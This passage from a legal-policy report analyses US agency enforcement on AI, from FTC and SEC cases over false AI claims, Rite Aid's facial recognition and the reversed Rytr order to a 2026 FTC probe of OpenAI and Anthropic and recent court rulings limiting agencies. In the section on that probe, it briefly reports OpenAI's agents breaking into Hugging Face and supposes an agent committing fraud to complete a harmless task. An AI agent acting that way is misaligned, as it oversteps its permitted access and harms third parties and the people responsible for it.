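The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, so the ruling did not change the FTC's authority over data security. But dozens of companies had signed similar orders, and LabMD, the first to challenge one in an appeals court, had won. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders, which were easier to defend and also more useful to other companies, because lawyers can learn little from an order that only requires reasonable security.

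Settlements with repeat offenders can be very powerful. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC could demand because the company had allegedly violated an order it signed in 2012. Some people thought even this was small next to Facebook's profits. Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove (2019) argued in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* that the agency needed help from Congress. Hartzog and Solove had put forward the common-law theory, but evidently didn't think settlements were enough.

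On this record, settlements can set default standards without action from Congress, at least among companies that employ privacy lawyers. They are less effective at giving people new rights. California's 2018 privacy law, the first general one passed by a state, let consumers see and delete the data a company held about them and refuse its sale, rights the FTC had never established through its cases.

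### Two kinds of AI case

AI companies also make promises, so the FTC can start by enforcing those promises, as it did with privacy. Most of its AI cases so far, and all of the SEC's in the table, concern what a company said about its AI, and very few concern harm the AI did to people.

| Company | Agency, year announced | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims about AI** | | | |
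| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | Said its models used clients' data to pick investments | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | Called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital | SEC, 2024 | Raised money for an AI trading platform it didn't have | $310,000 in penalties, plus repayment |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | Sold a "robot lawyer" it had never tested against real ones | $193,000 |
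| Evolv | FTC, 2024 | Exaggerated how well its scanners found weapons | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | FTC, 2024 | Said its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | Must have evidence for such claims |
| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Said its tool could make any website accessible to disabled users | $1 million |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Said its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Must have evidence for such claims |
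| **Harm done with AI** | | | |
| Rite Aid | FTC, 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers | Five-year ban |
| Rytr | FTC, 2024 | Sold a tool that could write fake reviews | Ban, set aside in 2025 |

### Exaggerated claims

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". It said the service could draft legal documents and let people sue without hiring an attorney. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's, and had no lawyers to check it. The settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop comparing the service to a lawyer unless it had evidence for the comparison.

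All five commissioners supported the case, including Ferguson, who endorsed it in a footnote to his dissent in the Rytr case on the same day. The FTC announced both cases as part of a group called Operation AI Comply. In the other three, it accused sellers of promising that AI would help customers earn money from online stores. It said one of them, Ascend, had taken at least $25 million from customers.

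In the Workado case, the FTC challenged the company's claim that its software could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing, barely better than a coin toss. Someone could lose a job or fail a course because of a wrong result, but the FTC's case was about the advertised figure, so the same errors would not have been deceptive if Workado had advertised 53%.

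The SEC's first cases of this kind, against Delphia and Global Predictions in March 2024, were similar. Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, said it fed clients' spending and social media data into a model that could spot promising companies before everyone else. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using client data this way, but kept making the claim. Global Predictions couldn't produce evidence for some of its claims about its forecasts. Together, the companies paid $400,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

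The SEC brought both cases under existing law. Advisers may not mislead clients, and an SEC rule on advertising requires them to be able to back up factual claims. Advisers can therefore learn from the cases that they should check their marketing, but not what to do if their software steers clients into funds that earn the adviser more. The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics would have addressed that problem.

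Cases about claims are easier for an agency to win because it can compare the advertisement with the evidence, often without examining the model. The FTC has also continued to bring them since the change of administration. It brought the Workado case under Ferguson, and when it set aside the Rytr order, it cited DoNotPay as the sort of enforcement it would continue. One fairly settled part of the default approach is that a company must have evidence for its advertising claims about what its AI can do.

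However, a company can comply by saying less about its AI. A landlord that buys a bad screening model and never mentions it has made no claim to anyone, so the cases on AI claims are of little use to a person the model wrongly rejects.

### Rite Aid and harm done by AI

The FTC's case against Rite Aid is its clearest attempt to set requirements for using AI. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. The system compared shoppers' faces with images of tens of thousands of people whom staff had linked to shoplifting or other trouble, and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Many of the images in the database were poor-quality shots from security cameras or employees' phones.

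According to the FTC's complaint, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single image over five days. The alerts occurred in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle, too many for one person to have visited in that time. Employees acting on false matches followed shoppers, told them to leave, called the police or accused them in front of friends and relatives. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

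In its unfairness claim, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to check the system's accuracy, train staff properly or keep track of false matches, and that it kept using the system despite signs that it was failing. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with these allegations and had ended a pilot in a limited number of stores more than three years earlier.

Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. If it later used any automated system that identified people by their bodies or behavior, it had to:

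- test the system before using it and regularly afterwards, including for errors that fell more heavily on people of a particular race or sex;
- train the employees who acted on its results;
- tell people when it added them to a database, and investigate their complaints;
- shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks.

The order is specific enough for another retailer to copy, and it avoids most of the vagueness the Eleventh Circuit had objected to. Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic commissioner, presented it as a baseline for what an algorithmic fairness program should contain. Nobody has published a count of how many retailers have adopted it.

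The order did little for the shoppers, and Rite Aid paid them nothing. The FTC had lost its usual way of getting refunds for consumers in 2021, and the company was in bankruptcy when it settled. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order now matters almost entirely as a guide to other companies.

Republican commissioners have also never had to vote on whether a company acts unfairly by using a poorly tested model. Three Democrats approved the Rite Aid complaint and order while both Republican seats were vacant. Ferguson's objections to the Rytr case don't obviously apply to this one, because Rite Aid ran the system itself and the FTC described people who had been hurt.

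### The Rytr order

Rytr sells a writing assistant with more than 40 functions for writing everything from emails to song lyrics. Subscribers paid $9 a month for up to 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text. In April 2021, Rytr added a function for writing reviews and testimonials. A user entered keywords or a product name and chose a tone, and Rytr produced up to three drafts.

In a complaint announced on 25 September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr's drafts often contained specific details unrelated to what the user had entered, so the drafts would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them. It also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, and 114 had each generated more than 1,000. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the service was unfair in itself.

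Rytr settled without admitting liability, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2025). Under the order, as described in the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Rytr was barred for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews, and had to submit compliance reports and keep records. The order imposed no fine. The final vote came on 16 December 2024, shortly before Khan's majority lost control of the agency.

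Since a 1922 Supreme Court case about cotton underwear labeled as wool, the FTC has been able to pursue companies that supply others with the means to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) argues that this deception theory covers products that are deceptive in themselves or have no honest use, and false marketing material that somebody else passes on. Rytr's tool, like a pencil or a word processor, could be used to write an honest review as well as a false one. In Ferguson's view, the supplier of such a tool is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to deceive. He also thought it was too early to regulate AI aggressively, and wrote that Congress "has not given us the power to regulate AI".

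Holyoak disputed the unfairness theory, arguing that the injury was speculative because the FTC hadn't identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also argued that the FTC had ignored the benefit to people who find reviews hard to write. Her example was a customer reviewing dog shampoo, who might see a line about shedding in Rytr's draft and realize that the dog's shedding had got worse. The SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from a software industry association, repeated her point about speculative harm and called the FTC's theory of liability unprecedented.

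The dissenters had the better argument about the complaint as the FTC wrote it. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use, but the FTC offered little evidence of that. Still, no user could have honest opinions about 10,000 products. The FTC could have alleged that Rytr saw accounts generating reviews at these volumes in its own records and kept selling them unlimited access. That narrower case would have come much closer to meeting Ferguson's test.

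### Setting the order aside

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The law firm Reed Smith notes that the FTC also had to review investigations begun under President Biden. On 22 December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

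The FTC may reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relied on the public interest. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners who took part, concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation couldn't benefit consumers, so any burden it placed on AI innovation was undue. Their reasoning closely followed the two dissents. Rytr consented, which let the FTC skip the usual notice and 30-day period for an answer.

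The order lasted 371 days of its 20-year term. A developer that removed a similar function because of it gave up the revenue for nothing and would have been better off waiting. Hogan Lovells described the reversal as a rare move, but other companies will remember it the next time the FTC tries a new theory in a settlement.

Lawyers now look to the reversal for guidance, as they once looked to the settlement. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* treats it as a limit on when the FTC can hold a toolmaker responsible. The reversal is clearer for developers than the order was, because the FTC explained which kinds of supplier are liable. But no court has reviewed this reading either, and the next FTC majority can reject it. Businesses that post fake reviews are still liable under the FTC's 2024 rule.

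### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September 2026. An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that the agency had opened it that summer (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). A senior FTC official was less consistent, telling the New York Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago" but also before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. If he did start it before the incident, it probably wasn't about runaway agents at first.

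On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands, each more than 50 pages long, asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use the marketing materials and policies to check whether the companies kept their promises, as it did in its privacy cases. The records of incidents and safeguards would be more useful for an unfairness case like the one against Rite Aid.

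The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, which doesn't sell chatbots to consumers and may be more useful to the agency as a witness than as a target. An outside evaluator's records could help show what a developer knew about a model when making safety claims about it.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, quotes an FTC spokesperson as saying people at other AI companies had also received such demands, though the spokesperson didn't name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors the same day. It told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force design changes to its models, and that it expected to keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny.

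The companies have said little else in public. Neither responded immediately when CBS News asked about the investigation in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). By early December the FTC had announced no complaint, settlement or decision to close the investigation.

Ferguson holds companies responsible for what their AI agents do. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that at the Reuters event in September, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid liability.

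This position is compatible with Ferguson's Rytr dissent, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its drafts, while OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The two positions are harder to reconcile when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent commits fraud to complete it, because the developer built the system that chose the method. Under the dissent's reasoning, the developer would be liable if it had reason to know that this would happen. That is easier to show after a year of published incidents than it was in 2024.

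### What would make it a precedent

The investigation can't guide anyone until the FTC publishes a result. Investigative files are generally confidential, so if the agency closes the case quietly, other developers will learn only that an inquiry took place.

A settlement would add much to existing practice only if it addressed a company's conduct as well as its promises. If the FTC alleged only that a company had exaggerated its safeguards, the case would resemble the one against DoNotPay, but with a much larger defendant, and developers could respond by promising less. If it alleged that running agents without adequate containment was unfair, every developer would have a reason to review its tests. The order would then need to specify precautions, such as isolating test systems from the internet, logging what agents do and reporting break-ins within a fixed time. After *LabMD*, a general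 instruction to keep agents reasonably secure would be hard to enforce against a company that fought it.

A contested case could set a much stronger precedent than a settlement. If a developer refused to settle and an appeals court upheld the FTC's theory, other courts could rely on the decision and a new chair couldn't withdraw it. But the FTC could also lose, as it did against LabMD, and any ruling would probably take years. A company that is about to sell shares has strong reasons to settle quickly, so a settlement is the most likely public outcome, even though it has the least legal force.

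How long a settlement lasts may depend partly on which commissioners supported it. Commissioners from both parties voted for the DoNotPay settlement. The Rytr settlement passed over two dissents, and the FTC set it aside after the dissenters' party took control of the agency. In 2026 the FTC has no Democratic commissioners, so even a unanimous vote would not show that Democrats accept the legal theory behind a settlement.

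## Defending agency action in court

Courts have had little chance to review agency action on AI, because most companies settle and agencies have finished few AI rules. The decisions that would govern a challenge mostly concern other subjects, such as fishing boats, subscriptions, tax software and junk faxes.

### Reading an old statute without deference

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, established in 1984, a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the exact question in dispute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if she would have read the statute differently or the agency had changed its mind. The US Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, and can no longer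 accept an agency's reading just because it is permissible.

The change matters most when an agency applies an old law to new technology. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the victim was a business, which makes it harder for the FTC to show "substantial injury to consumers." Under *Chevron*, the FTC might have won by formally adopting a reasonable reading of that phrase that covered the break-in. Now it would have to persuade a court that this is the best reading.

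Judges may still consider an agency's view of a statute. The Supreme Court has said that view is especially useful if it dates from around the time the statute passed and hasn't changed since. Agency views about AI rarely fit that description. Congress passed ECOA in 1974, but the CFPB didn't publish its first circular on complex credit algorithms until 2022, and it withdrew the circular three years later. Judges may also give weight to an agency's view when it rests on facts the agency knows well, so the CFPB would do better to show a judge test results on explanation software than a theory of what Congress meant.

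*Loper Bright* did not change other agency powers. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that courts must still defer in many cases to an agency's fact-finding and discretionary decisions. Congress can also give an agency discretion expressly, by telling it to define a term or using a word such as "appropriate". The judge then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave sound reasons. The rule on home valuation models has this protection because Congress let the regulators add quality standards they considered appropriate.

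During oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan asked about a future AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. Under the majority's approach, courts would respect those delegations if Congress wrote them into the text. H.R. 9125 would make such a delegation by letting agencies determine which uses of algorithms are likely to contribute to violations of existing law.

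The Court also preserved earlier decisions that had upheld agency actions under *Chevron*. But an old regulation that no court has upheld may still be open to challenge. In *Corner Post* (2024), decided three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation first injures the challenger. A lender founded in 2025 can therefore sue over a regulation from the 1970s.

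Agencies also lose deference when they loosen the law. If the CFPB says that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, a rejected applicant can ask a judge to read the Act differently. However, ECOA protects lenders that relied on the CFPB's regulation in good faith.

*Evolving Regulatory Oversight For AI And Asset Management* (Isaac, Klass and Rogers, 2024) suggested that without *Chevron*, agencies might regulate through enforcement rather than formal rules. Agencies would then avoid lawsuits challenging their rules. But if a company fights an enforcement case, the judge will still interpret the statute independently, so the agency avoids that review only when the company settles.

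### The major questions doctrine

Some measures also face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress, rather than a plausible reading of broad language, when the economic or political stakes are very high. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The majority was suspicious because the agency had found this power in a rarely used part of an old statute, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

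An opponent of AI rules could make much the same case. AI affects nearly every industry, the statutes are decades old, and Congress has considered dozens of AI bills but passed only narrow ones. In 2025, businesses challenging an FTC rule on canceling subscriptions made a related argument that Congress would not have authorized such a broad rule when it had already passed laws on specific subscription practices. The court decided that case on another ground.

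The best defense is that most agency measures on AI don't claim a new power. The FTC has policed false advertising for about a century, and it does the same job when the product is a chatbot. The agencies that lost major questions cases had usually moved well outside their normal work. In 2021, for instance, the Supreme Court blocked an eviction ban that public health officials had based on a 1944 disease-control law.

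The ban was also far more expensive than anything agencies have proposed for AI. The Court gauged its economic impact by the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid. Even the SEC's predictive analytics proposal would initially have cost firms less than 1% of that amount.

The doctrine has no fixed threshold, and a judge could look at the importance of AI as a whole instead of the cost of the rule being challenged. That would be a mistake for most measures, because a rule about chatbots that misstate fees, for example, doesn't decide the future of the technology. But the doctrine would seriously threaten a rule requiring developers to get the FTC's permission before releasing a model.

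### The subscription cancellation rule

An agency can have enough authority and still lose because it skipped a required step. A 1973 FTC rule covered subscriptions such as book-of-the-month clubs, which charged customers unless they declined the next book. In October 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to extend the rule to nearly all subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Sellers would have had to make canceling at least as easy as signing up.

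When the FTC proposes a rule of this kind, it must publish a preliminary analysis that compares the costs and benefits of the proposal with those of reasonable alternatives. Amendments to an existing rule are exempt unless the FTC estimates that they will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. In 2023 the FTC estimated that its amendments would have a smaller effect and skipped the analysis.

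An administrative law judge then checked the estimate. The FTC had counted 106,000 businesses that offered such subscriptions, so their combined costs would reach $100 million if each spent about $943. Even at the lowest professional rates, that would buy only 23 hours of work by lawyers, web developers and others. The judge thought 23 hours was unrealistically low. The FTC accepted her finding but went straight to the final rule and issued only the final analysis.

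In *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Eighth Circuit threw out the whole rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The FTC argued that the missing analysis made no difference, because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges replied that businesses had lost the chance to argue for cheaper alternatives early enough to influence the agency. They also worried that the FTC could avoid the analysis in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate of a rule's economic impact. Earlier that year, the Fifth Circuit had struck down an FTC rule on car dealers because the agency hadn't published an advance notice.

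A new FTC rule on AI would need the preliminary analysis regardless of the rule's cost, because the $100 million exemption covers only amendments. The FTC can easily avoid the mistake of skipping it. But the agency had spent five years on the cancellation rule, and to revive the rule after the decision, it would have had to return at least to the proposal stage.

The case also shows how hard it is for companies to time their compliance with a challenged rule. The Eighth Circuit had refused to pause the rule while it considered the challenge, so a seller that waited risked violating it, and a seller that rebuilt its website early paid for changes the rule never ended up requiring. Latham & Watkins' *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Click-to-Cancel Rule Days Before Compliance Deadline* points out that Section 5 still applies to cancellations, as do state renewal laws and a federal law on online subscriptions.

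### The private fund adviser rule

Good procedure doesn't help an agency that relies on the wrong part of a statute. In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. Among other things, the rules required regular statements of fees and performance and restricted special terms for favored investors. In June 2024 a unanimous three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit struck down all of the rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

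The SEC had relied on two provisions of the Investment Advisers Act. Congress added the first, Section 211(h), after the financial crisis, and the court held that it covers only "retail customers", meaning ordinary investors, and not investors in private funds. The second, Section 206(4), lets the SEC write rules to prevent fraud, but the court found no "rational connection" between fraud and these rules, as Baker McKenzie's *US court vacates the SEC Private Fund Adviser rule* summarizes.

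The SEC lost three weeks before *Loper Bright*, while *Chevron* was still in force. Industry groups quickly used the decision to oppose other proposals. MFA, which represents hedge funds, joined five other groups in asking the SEC to withdraw the predictive analytics proposal, which relied partly on Section 211(h).

The limit to retail customers would not have ruled out a version of that proposal that covered only ordinary investors. The court's other holding is a bigger problem for AI rules. Under it, an agency that uses an antifraud power has to identify the fraud and explain how each requirement would prevent it. A duty to disclose a hidden conflict of interest fits that standard well enough, but a duty to test a model for accuracy is harder to defend if nobody has lied about how accurate the model is.

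### Limits on money and in-house judgments

An agency can prove its case and still recover no money for the victims. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to obtain refunds because the provision authorizes only injunctions. The FTC lost an award of about $1.27 billion against a group of payday lenders. It can still seek refunds through a slower process that starts with an order from its own administrative judges.

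The Supreme Court also limited agencies' use of their own judges in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its administrative judges. The Court held that he had a right to a jury because the penalty was a punishment and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. The SEC must now seek penalties for fraud in federal court, including in cases about false claims about AI.

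In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) extended this reasoning to the FTC. The agency had accused Intuit of advertising its TurboTax software as free when most taxpayers didn't qualify for the free version, and had imposed strict conditions on such advertising for 20 years. The court threw out the order, even though it included no penalty, because a deceptive advertising claim is so similar to the old claims of fraud and deceit that only a federal court may decide it.

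Together, the two decisions make it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the slower route to refunds starts with an administrative order, so the FTC can't use that route in the Fifth Circuit if it can't obtain the order. The circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the FTC Act lets a company appeal an order anywhere it does business. Intuit is based in California and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and an AI developer with customers in Texas could do the same.

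The ruling also weakens the FTC's power to seek penalties from companies that knew the agency had condemned a practice in an earlier administrative case. The FTC can still send notices based on its old decisions, but it will struggle to produce new decisions about AI advertising.

The government didn't ask the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In a letter to the Speaker of the House in June, the US Department of Justice (2026) called the decision narrow because it covers only deceptive advertising and the FTC can still bring those claims in federal court. The FTC can get orders there but not refunds, and it can get an injunction only if a company is breaking the law or is about to. A company that has already dropped its false claims about AI may therefore escape.

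Cooley expects the FTC to rely more on specific statutes and rules, and on unfairness claims, which have no obvious equivalent in the common law. Unfairness claims fit cases like Rite Aid's, where a poorly tested system hurt people, better than they fit exaggerated advertising. The rule on fake reviews also becomes more valuable, because the FTC can enforce it without an administrative order.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases in favor of regulators. In the first, AT&T and Verizon had challenged fines of $57 million and $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Court voted 8–1 to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's procedure because nobody has to pay such a fine until the government wins a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) reports that a brief in the case listed at least eleven other statutes with similar procedures.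 Congress could copy the procedure in an AI law.

In the other case, *Sripetch v. SEC*, the Court held unanimously that the SEC can recover a wrongdoer's profits without proving that investors lost money, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). This should help in AI cases. If an automated adviser secretly favors its owner's funds, the SEC can measure what the owner gained, even if clients can never show what they would have earned elsewhere.

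The scope of *Jarkesy* is still unclear. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), by a lawyer whose organization supported the FCC in the AT&T case, argues that many courts have resisted broad readings of the decision and that the Fifth Circuit is an outlier. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about the Labor Department's in-house hearings on farm workers' visas, and its ruling could clarify which disputes agencies may judge themselves.

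### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice.

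The FCC didn't write a new rule. It issued a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of what existing law means. This had large consequences because people can sue over illegal calls. Tifft (2025), in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, gives the damages as $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing. Suppose a company makes 10,000 sales calls with an AI voice and has nobody's consent:

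10,000 × $500 = $5 million

10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million

When the FCC issued the ruling, many trial courts would have treated it as binding. A company that disagreed had 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court. A company that missed the deadline couldn't dispute the FCC's interpretation of "artificial" if a customer later sued.

The Supreme Court changed this in June 2025. McLaughlin Chiropractic had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited advertisements sent by fax. During the case, the FCC ruled that online fax services don't count as fax machines. This undermined the class action, according to National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power*. The trial court followed the FCC, but the Supreme Court held that trial courts must interpret the statute independently, according to Cooley's *McLaughlin Chiropractic* (2025). McLaughlin, the injured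 party, wanted a broader reading than the FCC's, so courts' independence doesn't always favor companies.

The company with the AI voice can now argue that the FCC was wrong, and a Georgia case shows how it might do so. In February 2026 a federal court there looked at another part of the same law with "fresh eyes" and held that a text message is not a "telephone call". *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that the judge relied on what the words meant when Congress passed the law, before text messages existed. Trial courts disagree about this, according to Hogan Lovells' *District Courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not Call claims* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported that soon after *McLaughlin*, two of them reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day.

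The company might argue that nobody in 1991 had heard a cloned voice either, but that argument is weaker than the one about text messages. Speech synthesizers were on sale well before 1991, and a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense, however human it sounds. Congress also listed artificial voices separately from prerecorded ones, so "artificial" should cover something other than a recording.

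A better argument is that an AI agent that listens and replies is more like a live salesperson than the one-way messages people complained about in 1991. But the statute has no exception for machines that hold a conversation, and a court that reads the text strictly would be reluctant to add one.

A judge would therefore probably reach the FCC's conclusion without relying on the FCC. The company would still have a reason to fight the case, since it could owe millions of dollars and no longer has to overcome a binding ruling. The FCC's reading would become much more secure if an appeals court adopted it, because trial courts under that court would have to follow the decision even if the FCC later changed its position.

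### Which AI measures are safest

The table ranks measures only by their risk of losing in court, from lowest to highest, so a measure near the top may still do little for an injured person.

| Measure | Most likely challenge | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give specific reasons for a credit denial | Arguments over how much detail a lender owes, since the duty itself is in the statute | Very low |
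| Rule on home valuation models | Whether the discrimination standard is an "appropriate" addition | Low |
| Rule on fake reviews | The FTC's procedure or its evidence that the practice is common | Low |
| FTC lawsuit in federal court over false AI claims | Little dispute over the law, but no refunds under Section 13(b) | Low for an order, high for money |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | A trial court may read "artificial" differently | Low to moderate |
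| Unfairness case over a badly tested system | No court has upheld the theory for AI | Moderate |
| General rule on AI testing under an old statute | Statutory meaning, major questions and procedure | High |

An agency that wants to impose a new duty can improve its chances in court by limiting the duty to one practice, relying on a power Congress expressly gave it, and publishing every analysis the law requires. It can also collect evidence of the harm first, since courts still defer to agencies on facts. These steps won't help much if the statute doesn't cover the harm.

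## Testing whether a rule survives a change of administration

A new administration may repeal a rule even if the rule could survive a court challenge. The effects test in Regulation B is a good test case because it was a binding rule, it lasted 49 years under presidents of both parties, and the CFPB removed it in 2026 through notice and comment.

### Forty-nine years of the effects test

Under the effects test, a lender could break ECOA without meaning to discriminate. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, added the test in 1977, a year after Congress extended ECOA to race, religion, national origin and several other grounds. It took the idea from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for jobs that didn't need one. The requirement applied to everyone but shut out far more Black applicants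 than white ones.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center article for lawyers who represent borrowers, quotes the regulation's old wording. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal "even though the creditor has no intent to discriminate". The lender's defense was that the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably have met equally well. In 1994 the Justice Department, the FTC and the bank regulators jointly endorsed disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Bills to limit ECOA to deliberate discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, and the CFPB kept the test when it took over the regulation in 2011.

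The CFPB proposed deleting the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, the regulation has stated that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender still violates the regulation by using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, but only if it intends to favor or disadvantage people with that trait.

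The rule also stops for-profit lenders from offering special credit programs for people of a particular race, color, national origin or sex. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now covers words and images but not decisions such as where to advertise. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging the others. The narrower ban matters for algorithms that choose who sees a loan offer online. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, the CFPB conceded that lenders might leave some groups out of their advertising campaigns.

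### The CFPB's reasons and the replies

The CFPB allowed 32 days, including Thanksgiving, for comments and received about 64,500. It acknowledged that most of them opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The opponents included consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress. Industry commenters generally supported the rule, but a group whose members include the online lender Upstart told the CFPB that disparate impact law gave companies a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination. Agencies don't have to do what most commenters want, and the CFPB adopted the rule largely as proposed.

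The CFPB's main argument is about the text of ECOA. As Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains, the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the law against age discrimination in employment because both contain phrases about effects. The age law, for instance, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's reasons. The CFPB concluded that congressional committee reports from the 1970s can't override that text.

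The CFPB also argued on policy grounds that fear of liability might deter lenders from adopting policies that would expand credit, and might push them to balance their results by race, which could violate the Constitution. The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the CFPB gave no example of either happening in the test's five decades. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), written by industry lawyers, welcomed the rule as a correction of theories that had often stretched beyond ECOA's clear language.

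Consumer lawyers reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe what employment law forbids. This is their weakest point, because the words were the Court's own and the employment statute also contained the phrase about adverse effects that ECOA lacks. Their better argument is that a Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs* with approval, and Congress later amended ECOA several times without removing the test.

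They can also use *Loper Bright*, which gives more weight to agency views that are early and consistent. That favors the 1977 reading, which was early and stayed consistent until 2026, over the CFPB's new one. But a judge who finds the text clear does not need any agency's view, and the current Supreme Court usually starts with the text and often stops there. No federal appeals court has squarely decided the question. Husch Blackwell notes that the Sixth Circuit has assumed ECOA allows these claims, while the D.C. Circuit has pointed out the missing phrase and declined to decide.

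### The lawsuits

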